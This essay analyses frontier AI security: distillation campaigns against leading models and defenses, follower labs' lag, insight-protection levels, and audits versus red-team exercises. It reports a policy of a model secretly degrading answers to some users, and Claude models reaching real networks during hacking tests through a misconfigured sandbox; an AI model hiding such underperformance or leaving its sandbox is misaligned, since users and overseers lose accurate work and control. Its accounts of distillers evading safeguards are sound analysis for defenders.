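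One company still sees only part of a rival's effort to collect answers. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable, whose safeguards on that subject are unusually strict. The safeguards spoiled the attempt, but their main effect was that Zhipu switched to an older Claude model and to another US developer's leading model, where its staff judged the safeguards to be weaker.

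This is a good reason for developers to share information. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The administration has promised to work with American companies to identify distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026), and the September advisory recommends comparing activity across providers. Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would worry Chinese laboratories much. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that the plan also needs measures on access to advanced chips and ways to hold the firms accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes the sanctions Congress is considering.

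### Making the answers less useful

A provider can also withhold its model's full reasoning. Claude now shows customers a summary instead. The final answer stays the same, but a rival model trained on the output has much less of the reasoning to learn from.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described tests of its defenses against distillation (summarized in ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and a model trained on them clearly improves at coding, cyber offense or biology. For the tests, the company trained models on transcripts from its own service. Replacing Claude's reasoning and its comments between steps of a task with summaries clearly reduced the improvement in coding and cyber offense, but the results for biology were mixed. The full set of defenses covered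 only Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

The test is sensible because it measures what a student model learns. But its threshold is 10,000 transcripts, and the campaigns Anthropic has reported are far larger. Alibaba's, at 151 million exchanges, was about 15,000 times that size. A defense that removed most of each transcript's value could still leave a distiller on that scale with plenty of value, although returns surely diminish as the collection grows. The mixed results in biology are also a particular concern, since help with biological weapons is one of the main reasons for keeping a model's capabilities from spreading.

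thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the need for summaries of a model's reasoning but points out that they make it harder for users to see what the model is thinking. An honest user who wants to know why an AI agent deleted the wrong files, for example, has less information.

The September advisory also recommends that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. Some of those suspects will be innocent. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so more than four in five of those receiving worse answers would be innocent. If the detector wrongly flagged only one honest account in 10,000, the innocent share would fall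 to about 4%. Honest customers who don't know their answers have been altered can't complain, so the provider may never learn how often it is wrong.

Anthropic had already tried something similar. In the system card for Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, it disclosed that the model would be less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, and that users would not be told when this happened. The measure was aimed at people seeking help to build competing models, not specifically at people collecting answers, but the same objection to secrecy applies. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that within two days of the release, Anthropic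 had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible.

Refusing openly is a better policy than secretly degrading answers, even though it gives the distiller some information. Customers need to know whether they are getting the product they paid for, and a doctor or engineer could come to harm by relying on a secretly degraded answer. Anthropic's reason for secrecy did have some merit. Anyone can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be stronger, and Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower and affect fewer innocent people.

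Even open refusals cause problems for people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's filters blocked some questions from independent evaluators. In Anthropic's own applications, an older model answered these questions instead, and evaluators had to search the logs to find which answers came from Fable.

The surest protection is to sell fewer answers. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, both of which it withholds from the general public. But Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, with stricter filters, so a distiller can still learn from much of the same capability. Restricting access can also fail. Unauthorized users had access to Mythos Preview in April, and thezvi thought distillation was the most worrying thing they could have done with it.

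Effective defenses against distillation could also make weights more tempting to steal. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects this as customer checks and other defenses make it harder to learn from Claude's answers. A firm that can buy millions of useful answers through a reseller has little reason to want an intelligence service to steal the weights for it, but would have much more reason if the answers stopped being useful.

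## Rebuilding the capability independently

A rival with no stolen weights and no access to a model's answers can still hire researchers, buy chips and try to build something as good. Controls on the original developer's weights cannot prevent this, because the rival does not need those weights.

Few projects are fully independent, because most followers learn something from the leader. What could have stopped them depends on how they learned it.

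| Route | What the follower takes from the leader | What the follower must supply | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The finished model | Chips to run it | Security around the weights |
| Distillation | The model's answers | Its own partly trained model, chips and engineers | Limits on who can use the model, and how |
| Theft of algorithmic insights | Secret techniques | Chips, data and engineers | Security around code, documents and staff |
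| Published papers and hired staff | Public techniques and people's experience | Chips, data and more engineers | Publishing less; employment contracts, in part |
| Independent replication | At most, the knowledge that it can be done | Everything | No security control; governments can restrict chips |

The line between hiring and theft can be unclear. A researcher who changes jobs is allowed to use general skills but not the old employer's trade secrets, and the two are hard to separate.

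### The value of knowing that it works

Much of the cost of research goes on ideas that fail. Suppose a laboratory has ten equally promising ideas, exactly one of which works, and each costs $50 million to test. On average it will test 5.5 of them and spend $275 million. A follower who knows which idea worked spends $50 million. A follower who knows only that one of the ten works saves nothing on the tests, but has a good reason to continue after four failures, when a laboratory without that knowledge might give up. (The numbers are invented.)

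*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which others soon match an achievement once someone has shown it is possible, as runners did after Roger Bannister. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

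The best-known case among language models is OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. When OpenAI previewed o1 on September 12, 2024, it said that it had trained the model by large-scale trial and error, but it hid the full reasoning and did not publish the training method in detail. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, on January 20, 2025. R1 was about as good as o1 at competition mathematics in DeepSeek's own tests. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a tenth of its figure for o1, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

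The 130 days are an imperfect measure of how long replication takes. DeepSeek had published R1's trial-and-error training method in early 2024, so it already had part of what it needed when o1 appeared. It was also a large operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

The US government's claim that DeepSeek distilled American models makes the case even harder to interpret. The listed models available in time to train R1 did not reason as o1 did, and o1's reasoning was hidden, so DeepSeek probably could not have copied the main skill directly. But DeepSeek built R1 from its V3 model, and trial and error works better when the starting model is strong. If V3 learned from GPT-4's answers, R1 benefited too. R1 is therefore good evidence that a follower can quickly work out an undisclosed method, but weak evidence that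 it can do so without help from the leader's models.

### Why know-how is hard to contain

A developer can slow its followers by keeping its techniques secret. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined how difficult this is. They list 44 attack vectors in nine categories, including hacking, human spying and compromised suppliers. Most come from RAND's earlier study of model weights. The six new ones exist mainly because people can pass on an idea by describing or showing it. These include risks from former employees and from outsiders who draw staff into conversation.

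The evidence is again expert opinion, this time from 20 specialists at a workshop in May 2025, half of whom attended remotely. They worried most about spying through people. They also thought even an amateur could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and departing staff, because exploiting them depends more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Know-how is spread over many places, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several other reasons why it is harder to contain than weights. An idea can be very small. Workshop participants said that the attention mechanism, the central idea of nearly all modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many employees need to know a technique in order to use it. Some techniques are also visible in the product. For example, anyone who used o1 could tell that it spent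 time reasoning, even without seeing the reasoning. The most valuable ideas are not noticeably easier to protect than the rest.

The study proposes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same grades of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. Each level builds on the one below and assumes that the developer also protects its weights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
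|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection and private test versions of internal models |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with access lists; an insider threat program; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption that separates compartments; strict travel rules; reporting of relationships |
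| ISL5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments; no remote work; living quarters on site |

The main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This limits what one spy or coerced employee can give away, but it also hampers research, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the added security of the upper levels was worth the cost. Those with intelligence backgrounds were more willing than cybersecurity specialists to pay for measures such as shielded rooms.

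How much protection a technique warrants depends partly on how soon rivals would find it anyway. Reorganizing a company to protect an idea that others will have in three months makes little sense, but some ideas stay useful for years. Someone who had obtained the method of training models on human feedback before its publication could have used it to improve every model they built afterwards, whereas a stolen weights file contains only one model. A developer might reasonably protect its weights strongly and its techniques less strongly, and the study allows for this.

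### How far behind the followers are

The best available measure of how fast others catch up is the lag between the leading models and the best Chinese or open-weight models, which anyone can download. Besides doing their own research, the developers who follow may have used published papers, hired former employees of the leading developers and distilled the leading models. A rival relying only on its own research would probably be further behind.

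Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the leading model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, uses a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

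p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave that model about 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it appeared to lag by only about two months.

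CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December. The UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cyber capability in October.

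| Source | What it measured | Follower | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | General capability, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | General capability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
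| CAISI | Cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI | Cyber, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The October figure does not show that the lag in cyber grew after July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

### How the figures can mislead

Several of these figures probably understate the lag. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and followers seem to do this more. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private test built by CAISI, which involves rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Comparisons of public models also leave out some of the leading companies'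 best models, which those companies keep to themselves.

Evaluations can also understate the abilities of open-weight models. AISI did not adapt its setup to get the most out of these models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt its developer had supplied.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, and in October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These percentages are differences in test scores and do not translate into months of lag. They also shrink as both sides approach full marks, even if the follower has not caught up on harder work.

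How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with the leading American models depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released K3, which rivaled the American leaders on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But when AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it was far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. K3's benchmark results therefore did not refute Amodei's claim, which was about cyber capabilities.

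A lag in months also measures only how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. On another index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2's score of 51 to an American model from 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 already had a score of 60, and GLM-5.2's developer might need much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

### How quickly the cost falls

Even a follower that never catches the leader can reach a fixed level of capability later, and more cheaply. For a dangerous capability, the fixed level may be what matters. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the cost after *t* years is

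10²⁶ / 6ᵗ.

The table also shows how long the training would take on 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for a good recent AI chip. The last column uses the older estimate of about threefold a year.

| Years from now | Operations, at sixfold a year | Time on 1,000 chips | Operations, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | About 8 years | 10²⁶ |
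| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | About 16 months | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | Under 3 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

At the faster rate, a project that only a very large company could attempt today would be feasible for a much smaller company in two years.

The starting point may be lower than 10²⁶ operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Compute is therefore a smaller obstacle to followers than many people assumed. This also suggests that much of the leaders' advantage lies in unpublished techniques.

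A comparison of two actual models shows a steeper fall in training compute. Epoch AI lists GPT-5, from August 2025, with a capability score of 150 and an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 followed in January 2026 with a score of 148 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 11 times fewer. At a sixfold improvement a year, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.3 in that time. Distillation might account for some of the difference, since Moonshot is one of the firms accused of it. Epoch AI also marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, and it may be too high, as Kaplan found the estimate for Claude to be.

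The calculation covers the cost of a follower's final training run but not of the experiments beforehand, on which MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more, according to Epoch AI. It also assumes that the follower knows the more efficient methods. Some innovations save more at larger scale, so a developer with few chips gains less from them.

### Why the lead could widen

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI doubts that a follower can make up a tenfold disadvantage. A follower is unlikely to make discoveries faster than its better-funded rivals, and ideas leak in both directions. Distillation helps more, but Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks the gap severalfold without closing it. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a follower that waited would need about 15 months before it could do the same work with a tenth of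 the computing, and the leaders would have advanced further by then.

In November 2026, the US government made chips harder for Chinese developers to get by restricting their use of data centers abroad. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the new rules and tighter blocks on distillation are already delaying Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The two measures may work best together. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output as China tried to offset the chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne's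 *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

These reports describe delays, not a permanent halt. Chinese firms may find other ways to get chips, and China may eventually make enough good ones itself. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was less sure about the longer term.

Secrecy could also widen the lead. Other laboratories followed o1 quickly, partly because OpenAI announced it and sold access to it. If a company used its best model only for its own research, rivals might not even learn that a new method worked.

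The largest uncertainty is how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase. The estimate covers only one company, and outsiders cannot fully check it because METR had access to internal data and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

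Suppose a follower starts seven months behind, the leader doubles its pace, and the follower continues at the old one. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the follower needs 19 more months to reach the leader's current level. A backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, would be only nine and a half months, because the leader covered those 19 months of progress in half the time.

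Followers can also use AI in their own research, as Alibaba did with Claude. If the follower in the example worked one and a half times as fast as before, it would end the year behind by 13 months of progress at the old pace, nearly twice the original gap. Yet the backward-looking lag would have fallen from seven months to six and a half. The lag in the published measurements can therefore hold steady or shrink while the lead grows.

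A growing lead would make the leader's weights more valuable to steal. In the first example, a thief who took them at the end of the year would skip 19 months of work instead of seven. The stolen model could also help with the thief's own research, but the thief would need enough chips to run many copies.

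## What an audit shows and what an attack exercise shows

As a developer's weights become more valuable to steal, its customers and government have more reason to ask whether its defenses would hold. They can ask for an audit, or look at what happened when a red team, a group of authorized attackers, tried to break in.

An audit shows only that the chosen safeguards existed and worked as described when the auditor checked them. An attack exercise shows only whether a particular team, working within set time limits and rules, reached a target. If the team reached it, a route existed, but a team that failed may have missed a route or run out of time.

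### Scans, penetration tests, bounties and red teams

People use "red-teaming" loosely, and in AI it often means trying to make a model give harmful answers. In network security, red-teaming differs from three other kinds of test.

A vulnerability scan automatically checks a company's machines against a database of known flaws. It covers many machines quickly but cannot find a zero-day. In a penetration test, people attack an agreed system, such as a customer website, and list the weaknesses they find. The defenders usually know about the test. A red-team exercise starts from a goal, such as copying a marked file out of the weight store, and the testers choose their own route through software, buildings or staff. Few of the defenders know about the exercise, so it also tests whether they notice the attack. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Nobody directs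 these outsiders, so a month without reports may mean that the system is secure or that nobody looked.

NIST's catalog includes most of these, which makes the usual opposition between catalogs and attack exercises partly false.

| Test | Label in SP 800-53 | In the high baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanning | RA-5 | Yes |
| A public channel for reporting flaws | RA-5(11) | Yes, but with no duty to pay rewards |
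| Penetration testing | CA-8 | Yes |
| Penetration testing by an independent team | CA-8(1) | Yes |
| Red-team exercises | CA-8(2) | No |
| Attempts to get past a building's physical security | CA-8(3) | No |

A developer that meets the high baseline has therefore paid for penetration tests. But CA-8 lets the developer choose how often the tests happen and which systems they cover, so it could test every three years and never include the weight store. FedRAMP has added red-team exercises to its version of the high baseline, so a developer that met RAND's SL4 benchmark would have to hold them.

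### How a certified cloud lost control of a signing key

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese state, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read people's email. Microsoft's systems use these secret keys to confirm that a user has logged in, so the group could forge that confirmation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

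Microsoft's cloud had a FedRAMP authorization, which is based on SP 800-53, and was certified under ISO 27001, the main international security standard. Yet the stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after a large outage. It did not finish building an automatic system to replace them, and it had no alarm for old keys. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts give access to business and government accounts.

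The board found that the government's compliance rules did not "consistently require" sound handling of such keys. The catalog's control for managing keys, SC-12, is in every baseline, but it lets the organization set the requirements. An assessor could therefore have confirmed that Microsoft followed its own rules for managing keys without asking whether a seven-year-old key should still work.

A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion through an alert its staff had written themselves, using logs that Microsoft at the time supplied only with a more expensive license. The alert had produced false alarms before, but they investigated anyway. Microsoft later examined 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but when the board reported, the company still did not know because it lacked the necessary logs. The board recommends that cloud companies keep logs on such keys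 for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards.

The case damages trust in certificates more than trust in controls. The board called the intrusion preventable because other large cloud companies already used safeguards that could have blocked or exposed it. Many of the board's remedies are also controls. It asked NIST to update SP 800-53 and FedRAMP to re-examine old authorizations and hold special reviews of important services. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who sat on the board, credits Microsoft with significant effort to improve its basic security.

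### Faults in the lists themselves

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens and colleagues audited three US standards, which cover tax data, credit card payments and the electric grid. They looked for security problems that would remain at an organization that complied fully, and found 148 of varying severity. Experts at organizations that use the standards checked 49 of these. They confirmed that 36 were present in their own systems and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

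The tax standard borrows heavily from SP 800-53, so some of these problems probably exist there too, although the study did not audit SP 800-53 itself. The study also assumed that an organization treats the standard literally as a checklist. NIST advises against this, but the compliance experts told Stevens and colleagues that organizations commonly do it. The researchers also had trouble reporting what they found, because standards bodies, unlike browser makers, had no clear process for receiving reports of flaws.

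In September 2025 the US Defense Department, one of the catalog's largest users, announced that it was replacing its process for approving computer systems. It described the old process as "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and promised automation, continuous monitoring and tests based on real threats. The department has enough experience with compliance that its criticism is worth taking seriously. However, the announcement is not evidence that the new process stops more intruders. The department also wanted to approve systems faster, and the new process still includes a set of critical controls.

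### What lists do better than attackers

A red team that gets in through a careless employee in its first week may never look at the backups, the door locks or the contract with the cleaning firm. An auditor who works through all 20 families of the catalog looks at all three, if only briefly.

Audits also make companies easier to compare. Suppose one developer held off five testers for three weeks, and another was breached by fifteen testers who had three months. A customer couldn't tell from these results which developer was safer. If both had reported on the same 370 controls, the customer could at least see which controls each developer was missing.

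Rules about controls are also easier to enforce than rules about the results of attack exercises. A regulator can require two-person approval, check for it and fine a developer that lacks it. Fining developers when a red team succeeds would be a mistake, because they would respond by hiring less capable teams.

Some evidence suggests that short lists of controls remove easy routes of attack. The UK government reports that organizations with Cyber Essentials, a certificate covering five basic kinds of control, make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. Organizations that seek the certificate were probably more careful to begin with, so the controls probably don't account for the whole difference. Most claims also involve criminals rather than intelligence services. Even so, a developer without the basic controls would be paying its red team to find weaknesses that a scanner could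 have found.

### What testers have found

CISA publishes accounts of some of its red-team assessments without naming the organizations. In 2022 it tested a large critical infrastructure operator that it described as having a mature cyber posture. The team moved between several of the operator's sites, and nobody noticed, even when the team tried to provoke a response. But multifactor authentication, an ordinary control from the catalog, kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team ran out of time before it could get into another, a deadline that a state would not have had.

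In 2023 CISA simulated a state attack on a federal civilian agency, which is legally required to follow NIST's catalog. The team got in through a known flaw that the agency had not patched and, separately, through phishing. It then took over the agency's main network, and the agency did not notice during the covert phase. In another assessment, published in 2024, the team got in with a tool that an earlier outside tester had left behind, which shows that testers can themselves create openings for intruders.

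Pentagon testers had similar results with weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2018 that in operational tests from 2012 to 2017, testers had found mission-critical flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. In one test, two people gained initial access in an hour and full control within a day. In another case, testers returned to find that only one of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment had been fixed. Program officials told the auditors they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic.

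These reports cannot provide a breach rate for AI developers because the tested systems were different from theirs, some of the tests are old, and CISA has reason to publish the most instructive assessments. The reports do show that organizations with many controls in place have often failed to notice a skilled team inside their networks.

The closest public case to an attack exercise on an AI developer took place in July 2026, when three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's systems under OpenAI's bug bounty program. They published their account in September. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that they reached OpenAI's code repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery. Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* reports that the AI use cost less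 than $3,000. OpenAI paid them $6,500.

The researchers began at OpenAI's public discussion forum, which runs on another company's software. According to Deutscher (2026), *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, the forum had a flaw that its supplier had left unpatched for about a year after a fix became available. The forum also shared a login system with far more sensitive services. 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese account of Wall Street Journal reporting, says the repository held algorithmic secrets but probably no model weights. The researchers stopped once they realized they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI's own review found "limited" reading of the repository, and the company released a fix within 14 hours of the researchers' report.

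An auditor could have examined the forum and the repository separately without considering that one might give access to the other. Attackers are good at finding such connections. But in March 2025 OpenAI had already announced continuous red-teaming by the security firm SpecterOps and an increase in its maximum bug bounty to $100,000 (eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) covers the increase). Either the earlier testers missed this route or it opened after they had looked.

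The cost falls within the budget RAND assigns to OC2, an individual professional hacker. The comparison is loose, because the attackers were three specialists who started with a version of Claude that Anthropic reserves for vetted security professionals. A state could easily match all of that. The case is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's algorithmic insights were exposed at the time to attackers far below OC5. It provides no evidence about the security of the weights, since nobody tried to reach them.

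A very simple test can sometimes find a mistake that a document review would miss. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had mistakenly left the connection open in an environment run by an outside company, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An assessor who read that the environment was offline would have had no reason to object, but trying to load a web page from inside it would have exposed the mistake in seconds.

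Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to first have the model look for ways out under close supervision. The weights were not involved, and Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute. But the SL5 Standard depends on isolated networks, so a developer that adopted it would need to keep checking the isolation.

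### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose ten red teams attack a developer, independently of one another, and all of them fail. If each had a chance *p* of getting in, the chance that all ten would fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest *p* that fits the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

After ten attack teams in a row have failed, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 26%, though this is an upper limit and not a best guess. A developer whose defenses fail against one team in four would still stop ten in a row about once in 20 times. An attacker who could make five independent attempts, each with a 26% chance of success, would have about a 78% chance of getting in at least once.

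| Clean exercises in a row | Highest breach rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A developer that has withstood one exercise has ruled out almost nothing. Few could afford 59 exercises with human teams, though automation may change this. On November 12, 2026, OpenAI presented a tool called Daybreak Red Team that automates penetration tests, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). A company could perhaps run 299 automated attacks in a month. But runs of the same model tend to miss the same weaknesses, so they don't count as 299 independent exercises. Ten exercises by one security firm have the same problem. The developer's systems also change between exercises, which makes older results less relevant.

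The calculation has a bigger limitation, which is that it describes only attackers like the testers. Take an observer who starts with a 5% belief that a developer could withstand an OC5 operation. Suppose that in half of the remaining 95%, the only routes that would work are ones testers may not or cannot use, such as coercing an employee. (The numbers are invented.) Clean exercises can never rule out those cases, however many there are, so the observer's belief cannot rise above

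0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475) ≈ 9.5%.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, passing a high-baseline assessment raised the same 5% belief to about 8%. On these figures, unlimited and perfect red-teaming would be hardly better evidence about OC5 than an audit. It would be much better evidence about criminals, because testers can copy their methods.

### Why exercises stay below OC5

The law is one limit on what an attack exercise can test. A developer can consent to attacks on its own systems, but not on its supplier's, on the telephone network or on an employee's home. Testers may not threaten an engineer's parents to see whether she gives in. Bug bounty testers work under further restrictions. OpenAI publishes rules for its program and offers a "safe harbor", a promise not to pursue researchers who break in under the program's terms.

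An attack exercise also has a much smaller budget than a state operation. Five testers working for twelve weeks provide 60 person-weeks of work, while an OC5 operation with 1,000 people over two years would provide 104,000, more than 1,700 times as many. A state may also use a zero-day it has kept for years, or access to a supplier that it arranged long before it was interested in AI. Nevo's proposal that intelligence agencies should attack the most important AI systems would close some of this gap, but even an intelligence agency could not coerce a developer's staff in an exercise.

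A developer can solve part of the problem by giving testers what they could not lawfully or cheaply obtain, which European testing guidance calls a leg-up. For example, an employee who knows about the exercise can play the coerced insider and try to take the weights using only her normal access. The developer then learns, without threatening anyone, what a coerced employee could remove and whether anyone would notice. The developer could also start the testers inside the remote-access gateway, as if a zero-day had worked. Neither exercise measures how likely the first step is to succeed, but this is a reasonable omission when the attacker is a state, because a developer planning for OC5 should assume that the first step will sometimes succeed.

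### Rules that require attack exercises

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires this kind of testing in finance. Banks and other financial firms that the authorities select must undergo "threat-led" penetration testing, generally at least every three years. A specialist first studies who is likely to attack the firm and how those attackers work. Testers then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least twelve weeks, while only a few people at the firm know about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the firm's defenders review the test together, and the firm must plan how to fix the weaknesses found.

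The rules also limit a firm's ability to choose friendly testers. A firm that uses its own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outsiders. After the test, the authority attests that the test followed the rules, whether or not the testers got in, so firms are not punished for hiring good testers. However, a bank's customers could easily mistake the attestation for a clean result, much as some of Microsoft's customers may have mistaken its authorization for security.

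A similar rule could work for AI developers, but the exercise would have to measure how much data the testers could get out before anyone stopped them. A bank mainly needs to keep its services running and its customers' money in place, so detecting an intruder after a week is often good enough, but a developer may lose its weights for good in that time.

### Ways to combine the two

The simplest way to combine audits and attack exercises is to have auditors follow up on the flaws that attackers find. The weapons program that had fixed only one of 20 flaws needed somebody with the authority to ask about the other 19, not another red team. Auditors are well suited to this because each repair is a specific thing they can check.

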